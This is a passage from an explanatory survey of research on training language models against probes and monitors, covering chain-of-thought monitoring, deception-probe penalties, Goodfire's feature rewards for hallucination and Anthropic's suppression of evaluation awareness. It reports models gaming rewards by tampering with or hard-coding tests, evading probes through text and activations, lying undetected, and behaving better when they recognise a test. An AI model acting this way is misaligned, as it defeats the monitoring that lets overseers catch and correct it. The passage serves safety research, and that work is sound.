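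The starting point for retraining also matters. If retraining starts from a version of the model that was never trained on the faulty examples, there is no learned fault that could remain hidden. Training the faulty model further on corrected examples takes less compute, but the fault may remain on some prompts, as Dubiński and colleagues found when they trained misaligned models on harmless data.

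The faulty language pairs would be an unusually easy target for such a repair, because a program can find them by checking whether the prompt and the answer are in the same language, and excluding cases where the user asked for a translation. No such simple check can find the text that teaches a model what villains are like, and removing all of it would also remove a large part of fiction.

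## Training a model against a deception probe

Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a probe's score from the reward while training on fixed answers. In most reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. If some of those answers show the unwanted behaviour without triggering the probe, training will reinforce them. A penalty meant to make the model honest may therefore teach it to hide the behaviour from the probe.

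### The "most forbidden technique"

The best-known evidence for this worry involves a detector that reads text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that had to make failing software tests pass and sometimes tampered with the tests instead of fixing the code. Researchers call exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task reward hacking. A second model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought and flagged plans to cheat, which were often explicit.

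OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In this experiment the monitor saw only the reasoning, not the model's actions, which made cheating easier to hide. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

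In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this recommendation into a general rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the tools they use to inspect that process. They need those tools to discover misbehaviour, and training against a tool teaches the model to defeat it. Mowshowitz quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The rule also covers indirect use, because if developers fix only the faults that a monitor finds, the faults it misses survive.

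*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the warning for straightforward training of language models but defends research on the idea. It points out that people seem to have a similar mechanism built in, since merely believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger the brain's reward system. In 2026, critics applied the phrase to Goodfire, which had used probe scores as a reward to reduce hallucination.

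### Four possible outcomes

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) tested the warning with probes. Earlier studies had rewarded harmful output directly, so the team built a coding task in which cheating arises without a direct reward. The model writes a short Python function and can see the test case used to score it. It can solve the problem in general or hard-code the expected result, and a length penalty gives hard-coding the higher reward. A deception probe scores the model's activations, and a high score lowers the reward.

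Training can end in four ways. The table shows how to tell them apart by running the probe on the trained model and the original model with the same text.

| Outcome | Behaviour | Probe score, trained model | Probe score, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Solves the problem | Low | Low |
| Open deception | Hard-codes the result | High | High |
| Evasion through text | Hard-codes the result | Low | Low |
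| Evasion through activations | Hard-codes the result | Low | High |

In the third outcome, the model has changed what it writes, so the probe classifies the text as honest even when the original model's activations are used. In the fourth, the text would still trigger the probe if run through the original model, so the trained model's activations must have changed. Evasion through activations is more worrying because other tools that read activations may also fail, and the text may not reveal it.

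Taufeeque and colleagues found that the probe penalty led some models to evade the probe through the text they produced. The activations also changed, but no more with the penalty than without it.

### Direct and indirect pressure

This result follows from the way policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, use a reward. Suppose that an answer y receives

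R(y) = r(y) − λs(y)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the probe's score and λ is the size of the penalty. The score depends on the model's weights because the probe reads the model's activations. If π(y) is the probability of an answer, the full gradient of the average reward has two parts:

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

The term E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The term E[∇R(y)] equals −λE[∇s(y)] and would lower the probe's score on the same text. Computing it requires backpropagating through the probe into the activations. Policy-gradient methods omit this term and treat the reward as a fixed number, so training doesn't directly push the model to disguise its activations.

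Indirect pressure remains because the penalty changes which answers training favours. The table shows four made-up answers to one problem, with a task reward of 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing it. The last three columns give the reward after the penalty.

| Answer | Probe score | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Honest, fails | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1 |
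| Cheats, high score | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −8 |
| Cheats, low score | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1 |

GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. With λ = 1, the average is 0.425, so training reinforces the cheating answer with the low probe score almost as strongly as the honest solution. Even the cheating answer that the probe flags receives more reward than an honest failure. With λ = 10, neither cheating answer receives more reward than an honest failure.

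A larger probe penalty can't help if a cheating answer scores as low on the probe as an honest one. By the end of training, models that evaded the probe through their text often had lower probe scores than honest models. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which preference training also uses to limit drift from the original model, can help here. In effect, it subtracts β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) from the reward for each answer y, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the answer's probabilities under the trained and original models. Suppose the probability of the low-scoring cheat has risen from 0.001 to 0.5. The log of that 500-fold increase is about 6.2, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.62, which cancels its reward of 0.6 in the column for λ = 2. An honest solution whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 loses only 0.09. The KL penalty therefore discourages evasion through unusual text, provided that the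 original model was honest.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that training produced honest models when both penalties were large enough. For all four models they studied, the honest versions passed the full set of tests as often as versions trained with no incentive to cheat, so preventing evasion did not reduce ability in this task.

### How large the penalty has to be

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the probe penalty in another coding task. They gave Qwen3-8B a prompt that permitted shortcuts, because the model rarely cheated without it. The results below are averages over 16 training runs per setting, measured on new problems.

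| Probe penalty λ | Cheating among passing answers (%) | Honest passes per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 27.4 |

A penalty of λ = 0.5 had almost no effect. Jiang and colleagues explain that when λ is 1 or less, a cheat that the probe catches can still earn more reward than an honest failure, as in the made-up example. The KL penalty mattered less. In a related comparison with λ = 10, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.0001 reduced cheating from 5% to 3%.

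In the same experiments, the model evaded detection when Jiang and colleagues replaced the probe with a simple classifier that uses only the words in the answer. Cheating returned, reaching 46% of passing training answers by step 240, and the classifier missed nearly all of it. The activation probe, which was not used for training in that run, flagged 96% of the cheating.

### Lie detectors in preference training

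A developer can also use a detector earlier, when choosing which answers the model should prefer. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a plan to save money on human labelling. Cheap labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless they are warned. A probe flags suspicious answers for them, and these answers then go to expensive labellers who can recognise lies.

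Cundy and Gleave simulated these labellers on 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. They trained the probe on 5% of the examples and assigned values of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. The simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. A model would therefore earn the most reward by lying without being caught, and they wanted to know when training would produce this behaviour.

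How often the model lied after training depended mainly on the share of lies the probe caught. A Llama model trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of its answers when the probe caught less than about 70% of lies, and in 8% when the probe caught 95%. With weaker probes, the KL penalty, β, decided the outcome. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, values of β below 0.05 gave mostly undetected lies, while larger values brought the rate towards zero. When the probe caught about 90%, β made much less difference.

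DPO kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Because its training answers are fixed, the model cannot learn by trial and error which lies the probe misses. The simulated labellers still preferred many lies, and DPO models became somewhat more deceptive as the probe became weaker.

Evasion was also incomplete. Lies from one deceptive model scored just below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above typical true answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. All these scores come from the original model's activations, so the experiment measures evasion through text but not any change inside the trained model.

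Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, applying strong KL penalties and monitoring separately for evasion. They doubt that strong KL penalties will suit the largest models, because developers of reasoning models increasingly use small values of β, the penalty's coefficient. Their starting models had also already learned to be honest, and the KL penalty helped to preserve that honesty.

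### Probes that fail without any penalty

A probe can become unreliable even when nobody trains against it. Taufeeque and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

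General deception probes, trained on other kinds of dishonesty, started with an AUC of about 0.99. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the coding task, with no probe penalty, their AUC fell to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on examples from the task had an AUC of 1.00. The activations still differed between hard-coded and honest solutions, but no longer along the directions that the general probes used.

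The models' stated views also changed. Before training, 10% to 40% of their responses endorsed hard-coding as acceptable, compared with 45% to 65% afterwards. One explanation is that the models came to represent hard-coding as honest. A general deception probe would then give it a low score, even though the developer still considers it deceptive.

A low AUC alone cannot establish that explanation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a Gemma model on a game in which it tells a secret number, 0 or 1, to an ally and gives the opposite number to a rival. With allies, the true number and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations may learn either one. Averaged over three training runs, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.00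 on the same activations.

The near-zero score shows that the ally probe mostly followed the required answer, while the true number remained easy to read. The game is simpler than most deception because the prompt states the number. The second probe also had more training examples. Jayabahu does not claim that the same confusion caused the drop in the coding task, but the result is a reason to test a failed probe against a fresh one before concluding that a model has stopped representing the truth.

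How much a probe deteriorates also depends on the training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes from base models still worked after the models were fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. In its preliminary check of some models trained with reinforcement learning, the activations had hardly changed.

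In practice, a developer needs labelled examples of the misbehaviour to train a fresh probe. Taufeeque and colleagues could supply them because a program can detect hard-coded answers. A developer who does not yet know how a model misbehaves would have only the general probes, which failed.

### When a probe penalty fails

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) follows up an encouraging earlier experiment by the same researchers. They had trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that checked its answers. The model almost never did this at first, but after ordinary training it exploited the loophole in 79% of its test answers. A probe penalty prevented this in all three training runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training.

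In a minority of runs in that experiment, cheating spread despite a probe or a language-model judge. The detector's accuracy in those runs fell by about 16 percentage points during training. This suggests that the models were finding answers the detectors missed, but there were too few runs to be sure.

Accuracy alone does not determine whether a penalty works. In the earlier experiment, an answer earned 0.5 points for its format and 3 more for passing the check, and a detected cheat lost 3. If a detector catches 90% of cheats, the average reward for cheating is

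0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is higher than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Honest attempts averaged about 1.25 when the model solved roughly 35% of the problems, so cheating is attractive mainly on problems the model can rarely solve. In the 2026 experiments, all unmonitored runs on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on an easier set.

The follow-up used ten runs for each setting, and most runs with a probe penalty still ended in cheating. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier probe was trained on examples of cheating on the same kind of task, while the follow-up's standard probe was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three of their own unmonitored runs, the penalty again suppressed cheating.

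In the follow-up, Wong and colleagues also contradict *The Obfuscation Atlas* by concluding that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to produce evasion through activations. In the runs with the standard probe, the model first evaded it through text. Once cheating was common, the activations changed too: the trained model had lower probe scores than the original model on the same answers.

This is consistent with the argument about gradients, which only rules out directly training the model to change the activations behind a given text. Answers differ in their activations as well as their wording, so hundreds of steps that favour low-scoring answers might gradually shift the activations too. The experiments support a role for the penalty. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, the activations did not shift, although some models still cheated through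 text.

A probe can lose accuracy even when the penalty succeeds. The probe trained on three unmonitored runs suppressed cheating when the researchers repeated those runs, and its scores on identical text did not shift. In seven new runs it also suppressed cheating, but those scores fell by an average of 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale. A developer who saw only honest answers would not have known the probe had become less reliable.

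Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but were associated with larger shifts in the activations. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs produced almost no correct answers. These results complicate the advice to raise the penalty until the model becomes honest.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to a simulated medical chat where the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Simply penalising the answers that the probe flagged did not reduce this sycophancy. It fell by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty incentive, when they flagged more answers, discarded the flagged answers instead of penalising them, and included easier questions. Accuracy fell by about one point.

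### Sending the gradient through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applies the direct pressure that policy-gradient methods leave out. For each token, it adds a loss of

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's output and a positive value signals the unwanted property. The loss is zero only when z is −1 or lower. Its gradient passes through the probe into the model, so training can change the activations without first finding a better answer. A KL penalty limits changes on ordinary requests.

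With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero but the models continued to comply with harmful requests, as Mowshowitz's rule predicts. The researchers then retrained the probe a little after every change to the model, using the same labelled texts but the model's current activations. This reduced harmful compliance and made a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, more honest. Its honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own stated beliefs, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several. Its general abilities did not decline.

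Updating the probe made little difference to honesty in the experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because a gradient computed through a frozen probe can quickly push activations across the probe's decision boundary, while a policy gradient is not computed through the probe and cannot push them across it as directly.

After training with the updated probes, new linear probes detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 in the original model. New probes could also still detect harmfulness in the models that had evaded a frozen probe. Training had made the probe in use ineffective without erasing the information that a new probe relies on.

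Behaviour improved less completely for harmful requests than for honesty. The models almost never refused outright. They often treated dangerous requests as harmless, and many answers, especially from a Mistral model, were garbled. The probe loss penalises activations that look harmful but does not specify what a good answer contains.

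## Rewarding a model by its own internal signals to reduce hallucination

The deception experiments used a probe to penalise answers that looked bad, but a probe can also supply the main reward for answers that look good. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes this way to reduce hallucination, which is when a model states something false as fact. This project led critics to accuse Goodfire of using the forbidden technique.

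Hallucination is hard to train away because a person or a model with web access has to look up every claim, and reinforcement learning needs millions of these checks. But a model's activations often indicate that a claim is doubtful even when the text sounds confident, and a probe can detect this with little compute. Prasad and colleagues use this signal as a reward in their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

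### One answer, step by step

They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google chat model, on LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts asking for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. To get labels for the probes, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, with web search to check nearly 5 million claims from Gemma's answers. It labeled 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and reached no verdict on the rest.

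One test prompt asked about Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States, a US Supreme Court case. The trained Gemma began by describing a raid on a logging operation. The system handles such a claim in four steps:

1. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the system intervenes.
2. In a separate prompt, Gemma reads that a grader has questioned this claim in a student's text. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation.
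3. Another probe scores the continuation. Corrections and retractions each have their own probe.
4. During training, this score determines the reward. In the main test, Gemma instead writes 32 continuations. The system takes the most common action among them, inserts the highest-scoring continuation of that kind, and lets Gemma carry on writing.

In this example, Gemma wrote that there had been no raid on a logging operation and that the government had seized company records. Gemini graded this as a successful correction. But later in the same answer, Gemma wrote that it did not know the case, and then repeatedly described the case and retracted the description. About 3% of answers failed this way. Training had not included answers with inserted corrections, so Gemma had never learned to continue from them.

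### From a score to a reward

Prasad and colleagues trained the scoring probes on Gemini's grades of about 660,000 continuations by the original Gemma. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions. Equal rewards would therefore favour retracting everything, so the researchers let corrections receive higher rewards. In the table, p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the continuation succeeded.

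| Continuation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, mentions the student or grader, or takes a different action from the one announced | 0 |
| Retraction | 0.65 × (p − λ), with p − λ kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Correction | p, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Correction that lacks some of the original claim's detail | As above, but at most 0.65 |

The number λ starts at zero and changes after every round of training:

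new λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 60% of the usable continuations are retractions, λ rises by 0.04. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.8, a retraction receives a reward of 0.455 (0.65 × 0.7), while a detailed correction receives 0.8.

The results during training show why this balance was necessary. After 60 steps, Gemma retracted half of the false claims that the probes detected, but corrected fewer than 3%. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

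### What the 58% measures

Prasad and colleagues report that RLFR reduced hallucination by 58%. This figure compares the trained model running with the probes to the original model running alone. The table breaks down the reduction using averages from 999 test prompts.

| Stage | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma, nothing inserted | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma, with continuations inserted | 9.6 |
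| The same, after counting the effect of the continuations themselves | 7.4 |

Training alone accounts for 10 percentage points of the reduction. Another 35 points come from inserting the continuations, which seem to make Gemma more careful in the rest of the answer. The last row subtracts the 3.1 false claims that Gemma corrected or retracted and adds the 0.9 true claims that it wrongly changed, which increases the reduction by a net 13 points.

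A developer who released the trained weights without the probes would get only the first 10 points. Even those 10 points are notable, because training rewarded the continuations, not the original answers.

With the same monitoring and insertions, the original Gemma produced 31% fewer false claims, so more than half of the headline reduction does not depend on RLFR training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the continuations collected for the probes raised the original model's reduction to 39% in a single evaluation, but did not improve answers without insertions.

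Probing Gemma worked better than asking it to grade itself. Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations per claim from the original model and selected the best using either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings. Selecting with the probes resolved 34% of the false claims that had been caught, while selecting with the written ratings resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on the written ratings had made the model hallucinate more.

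Training made the model less likely to stand by true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, a side effect that is easy to miss in the total. The original Gemma stood by these claims 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, because the reward rules offer nothing for maintaining a claim. About one flag in seven was a false alarm, so a user would regularly see the model withdraw something true.

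Scoring the continuations with probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818 in computing time. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring them with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064, assuming one web search per continuation, 32,768 continuations per step and $35 per thousand searches. The comparison leaves out the cost of labels for the probes. Grading 660,000 continuations to produce them would cost about $23,000 at the same price, although a developer would pay this only once.

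### Safeguards against evasion

The most important safeguard is a frozen copy of the original Gemma. During training, the new model writes a continuation, the frozen copy reads it, and the probes read the copy's activations. The score therefore depends on the text alone:

reward = s(text, original weights)

A model could not earn a higher reward by disguising its own activations, because the probes don't read them. This is stricter than the usual policy-gradient set-up, where answers with unusual activations can still earn a higher reward even though no gradient passes through the probe.

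Even with the frozen copy, the model can still evade the probe through its text, for example by wording a false correction so that the probe classifies it as successful. Cundy and Gleave's models evaded a probe on the original model this way.

Two other safeguards address this problem. Prasad and colleagues kept the probes small, arguing that a large reward model can fit limited labels in many ways, some of which a model in training can exploit. Their probes are still more complex than the linear ones in most of the deception work because they use attention to combine information from many tokens. The original Gemma also judges each continuation for legibility and substance. A correction must name the error and give a specific replacement to count as substantive. These judgements test whether a continuation is specific but don't check its truth.

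After training, the model made fewer errors while making about as many claims. Without insertions, its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison, Gemini picked the trained model's answer for 508 of 999 prompts. Accuracy on MMLU fell by two points, and scores on nine other benchmarks stayed within about one point.

### Testing the probes after training

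Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the scoring probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. They had the trained model write 32 continuations per claim and selected the best one twice, first with the probes reading the trained model and then the frozen copy. In both cases, about 55% of the caught false claims were corrected or retracted. The probe that flags doubtful claims also still worked, catching 61% of the false claims in the trained model's answers and 62% in the original's.

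This is good evidence that the activations did not move away from the probes. But selecting the best of 32 continuations only requires the probes to rank them correctly. If training had shifted all the scores up or down together, the test would not have detected it, and a monitor with a fixed threshold could still have failed.

The test also cannot detect evasion through text, because misleading wording would distort the probes' readings with either set of activations. Gemini's grades provide the evidence against such evasion. With a single continuation per claim and nothing inserted, the share of caught false claims that Gemma resolved rose from 17% to 52% over training.

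Hallucination may also be an easier case than deception. A model that doesn't know a fact can say so and be rewarded, so it has little need to fool the probe. Jiang and colleagues' coding model, by contrast, often had to choose between cheating and failing. Prasad and colleagues' result covers one 12-billion-parameter model and 360 training steps, and they accept that longer training might lead the model to evade the probe. Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, calls the finding "only a first data point".

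### Intentional design and its critics

Goodfire presents RLFR as the first example of a larger plan, which its chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, described a few days before the paper in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He argues that developers now train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again, without seeing what each example teaches. "Intentional design" would use interpretability to see what each example teaches during training and choose what the model learns.

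McGrath's example is a text that solves a mathematics problem in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. A developer can use an SAE to separate the two effects by combining each feature's strength with the gradient, much as SHIFT does to rank the features behind a classifier. The developer could then keep the changes related to mathematics and reject those related to pirates. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the style another way, as Grant and colleagues found with an evil persona. McGrath's principle is to give gradient descent an easier way to fit the data rather than "fighting" it. The essay gives no algorithm, but it lists preventative steering and CAFT among its inspirations. Goodfire's later work on preference data is a more developed attempt.

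Critics share Mowshowitz's worry that optimising a model against a tool makes the tool less reliable, and they want to reserve interpretability for testing models. One critic argues that internals deserve more protection than behaviour because a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and the activations, but has nothing further to check after training on the activations themselves.

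The same critic worries that AI companies tend to assume a useful technique is harmless until someone demonstrates otherwise, so a method that appears to stop reward hacking could spread before anyone has a reliable way to check it. Others suspected that Goodfire planned to sell such methods to the leading AI companies. McGrath writes in his essay that any solution would need extensive testing before anyone used it in a frontier training run.

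Neel Nanda, who worked on CAFT and on Wong's experiments with probe penalties, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that whether internals are a worse choice than outputs is an empirical question. Internals might be the only place to check some things, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a test set, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy.

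Nanda is more concerned about methods that regularly retrain the probe. Each new probe finds the concept wherever it has moved, and continued training may eventually make the concept unreadable to any probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found no such effect, but much longer training could give a different result.

In *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong discussion, Steven Byrnes takes a position between the two sides. Byrnes thinks that some ways of connecting a model's internals to a reward would help and others would make every problem worse. Byrnes also thinks that telling them apart will require a theory of how the whole system learns, and expects this theory to look quite different from Goodfire's work.

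Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that it would be bad to apply these techniques to "alignment critical properties" at the current level of understanding. Balsam reported that models evaded the probe in some cases but not in others, and doubted that the techniques would prevent deception under very strong training pressure. But Balsam sees no way to make models safe without shaping their training, and therefore opposes banning a whole class of methods.

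### Reserving measures for checking

Much of this dispute is about which measures of alignment to reserve for checking models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, has proposed that developers may train on some measures as long as they reserve others and don't train on those or anything remotely similar. Many defenders of the research accept this rule. It allows developers to use a probe in the reward, but a second probe for the same property may then be too similar to serve as a check.

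Defenders point out that developers have many possible backup probes, since they can train new ones on other data, at other layers or after the model's training has finished. Chain-of-thought monitoring offers fewer backups, because once a model stops writing down its plans, every monitor that reads its text will miss them.

McGrath proposes training with tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, and reserving slower, more thorough ones for a final test, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model for a long time. However, McGrath concedes that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts. If training pushed a concept into a form that breaks those assumptions, several tools could fail at once.

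It is hard to establish in advance that two detectors are independent. Suppose that detectors A and B each catch 900 of 1,000 bad answers. If their errors are unrelated, B catches 90 of the 100 that A misses, but if their errors overlap heavily, B might catch only 20. Training against A favours the answers that A misses, so B's success rate on bad answers could stay at 90% in the first case and fall to 20% in the second, even though it was 90% on the original model in both. Measuring the overlap beforehand helps, but training may also produce new kinds of bad answers on which neither detector has been tested.

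RLFR has this problem in a mild form. The probes were trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemini also graded the final results with largely the same prompts and tools. The test prompts were new, but a false claim that Gemini consistently accepts could earn a reward during training and also pass the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues spot-checked more than 500 labels by hand with their own web searches, which is a more independent measure, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

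Developers can also break Kokotajlo's rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for mistakenly applying training pressure to chains of thought, and warns that there are many ways to make the same mistake with other measures meant for checking models.

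## Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested

A test of behaviour is a useful held-out measure only if the model acts in the test as it would in ordinary use. Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 of 100 test scenarios, it will misbehave in only about 2 of the 100.

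Researchers can discard the scenarios in which the model mentions a test. But if it mentions one in only 40 of the 80 scenarios where it recognizes a test, they are left with 60 scenarios and the same 2 cases. The measured rate is then 3.3%, still only a third of the real rate. To correct the remaining error, they have to detect or prevent recognition that the model does not put into words.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an early attempt at both in 2025. Anthropic had tested the model with an automated auditor, a second model that invents scenarios and plays the other parts. In about 13% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 refused or remarked that something looked like a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early version mentioned being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. When AISI directly asked this early version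 to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. The model may therefore have become more likely to mention tests without becoming better at spotting them.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, saw no strategic deception from Sonnet 4.5 in tasks where comparison models deceived up to 12% of the time. Apollo could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 avoided deception partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests.

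### Finding the directions

Anthropic looked for signs inside Sonnet 4.5 that it recognised tests by training an SAE on the model's middle layer and comparing feature strengths in an early version and the finished model. On tests of misalignment, several features related to fakery were much stronger in the finished model. Anthropic picked out four, which it labelled fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and "Rationalism and AI safety".

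Some of these tests were honeypots, made-up tasks that give a model a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. For the honeypots, Anthropic measured the features on the prompts alone, so the increase could not have come from the model's remarks about being tested.

Anthropic added six more SAE features and four steering vectors built from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair described the text that followed as either a fictional or real scenario. Another described the assistant as either being tested through a simulated conversation or simply having a conversation.

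A separate method exaggerated whatever had changed between two models, without choosing a direction. For each possible next token, Anthropic computed

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If a token scores 3 in Sonnet 4.5 and 1 in the older Sonnet 4, setting α = 1 gives it a score of 5. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, sometimes where Sonnet 4.5 had not. This suggests that some recognition was already present in Sonnet 4.5's scores even when it did not appear in the text.

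### Sonnet 4.5 with recognition suppressed

Anthropic then steered against each of the 14 directions, at every token, while the model took the tests. The table gives percentages of scenarios.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80 | 0 | 0 to 8–9 |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100 | 0 | Up to a few |
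| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The 8–9% rate is the highest that any vector produced, and most produced either 0% or 1–5%. Eight misaligned answers to 100 prompts are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without steering, so this test does not establish that the suppressed model still misbehaves less than Sonnet 4. The difference is clearer on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time.

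As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random SAE features with vectors of the same length. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so disturbing the activations was not enough to cause the misaligned actions.

In one honeypot scenario, the model has been leaking its employer's techniques to students and gets a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. With the testing-versus-conversation vector suppressed, it deleted the files. Unspoken recognition that it was being tested may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual even for misaligned answers, so the steering may simply have made it reason less well.

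In longer conversations with the automated auditor, suppression made the model go along with harmful instructions more often. For example, with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The model did not start to pursue goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers and suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

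Steering experiments don't measure how much a feature normally affects the model's behavior. Anthropic therefore also sampled ten unsteered answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that did not mention a test, the four original features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic tried to reduce the causes of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.5 by removing honeypot-like environments and other material from training. It added no data to discourage recognition and did not penalise it directly. In AISI's tests, an early version mentioned being tested in about half as many scenarios as Sonnet 4.5 (12.7% compared with 26.5% without written reasoning). When asked directly, however, it was 2 to 3 percentage points better at telling tests from real use. By the end of training, it mentioned tests about as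 often as Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing recognition increased misbehaviour only slightly, and in only a few settings.

Anthropic checked whether suppression had removed Claude Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested. It used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to interpret the activations at 50 random tokens in each answer to a blackmail test. Steering almost eliminated statements by the model that it was being tested. Unspoken recognition fell substantially but remained fairly common, so the steered model's behaviour was not reliable evidence of how it would act if it believed its situation was real.

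The absolute rate in this check is hard to interpret because a transcript counted as aware if the oracle's output for even one of the 50 tokens mentioned an evaluation. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation for 1% of tokens, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of transcripts from a model with no awareness of being tested.

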